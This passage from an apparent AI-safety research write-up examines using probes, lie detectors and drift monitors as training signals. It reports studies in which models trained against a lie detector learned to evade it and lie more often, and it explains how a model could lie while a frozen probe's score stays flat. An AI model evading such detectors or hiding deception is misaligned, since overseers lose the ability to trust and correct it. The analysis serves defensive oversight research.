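Earlier work found that the outcome depends on how the probe is used in training. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried two methods on a one-billion-parameter model. They first trained the model on toxic comments with a frozen probe's score added to the loss as a penalty. The penalty barely helped, as 35% of answers were toxic with it and 38% without it.

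Their second method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. They used a probe to choose the less toxic answer in each pair. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when a text classifier made the choices. New probes fitted after training had an AUC of 0.93 when the probe had made the choices and 0.77 when the classifier had. Wehner and Fritz think that training the model to tell the answers apart by their probe scores favours keeping the features that the probe uses. That is plausible, but they ran each method only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three answers.

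Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case in which training rewarded successful lies. A lie detector helped to label the training data, with a value of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. If the detector catches a share r of lies, the average value of lying is

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

which is less than 1 once r exceeds a third. A model that lied indiscriminately would then do worse than an honest one, but a model that learned which lies went undetected would do better than both.

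When models were trained against the lie detector with GRPO, some evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when the penalty for departing from the original model was strong enough. DPO, which gave the model less chance to explore because it learned from fixed pairs, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) also used deception probes in reinforcement learning. The ETH and Tübingen researchers conclude from both studies that the quality of the detector, the training algorithm and the penalty for departing from the original model all affect whether training improves behaviour or just hides bad behaviour from the detector.

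### Using a drift detector to select or correct runs

A drift detector used as a training signal would be a frozen probe, since its directions come from the original model. It may be especially unsuitable for this use. Frozen probes failed in the ETH experiments because activations moved as a group along the probe's direction, and a drift score measures only the average movement along a direction. If a developer penalised drift towards dishonesty, the model could start to lie while its score stayed at zero.

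Using the detector only to reject finished runs puts less pressure on it, because the score never enters training. Suppose a developer screens 100 dangerous models and 100 safe ones. At the rates Nghiem and colleagues measured for checkpoints, the monitor misses 1.8% of the dangerous models and flags 2% of the safe ones. About 98 safe models and two dangerous ones pass, so roughly 2% of the accepted models are dangerous. But if the developer keeps changing the data and settings until the score looks good, the search may favour dangerous models that the monitor misses. If the monitor then misses half of the dangerous models, 34% of the accepted models are dangerous. Fel and colleagues likewise count adjusting rewards or training settings in response to observed hacks as an indirect pressure on monitors.

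The same caution applies when a developer adds a direction during training to correct a run, then checks the result along that direction. A good score would show that the correction had reached its target, but not that the model's behaviour had improved.

It is safer to decide before training which measurements will guide the runs and to keep others for a final check. A second direction for the same concept is only partly independent of the first. Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes, each fitted on different examples, had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.25, so training against one can affect the others. The reserved checks should therefore include behavioural tests as well as other directions. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* adds that training or iterating against a detector is more useful when the detector is more robust.

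A developer who starts correcting runs by their drift scores also needs to recalibrate the monitor. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor, which relates drift to misbehaviour, on runs in which nobody was trying to keep drift low. The developer would need new calibration runs corrected in the same way, and some of them would have to be dangerous despite the correction.
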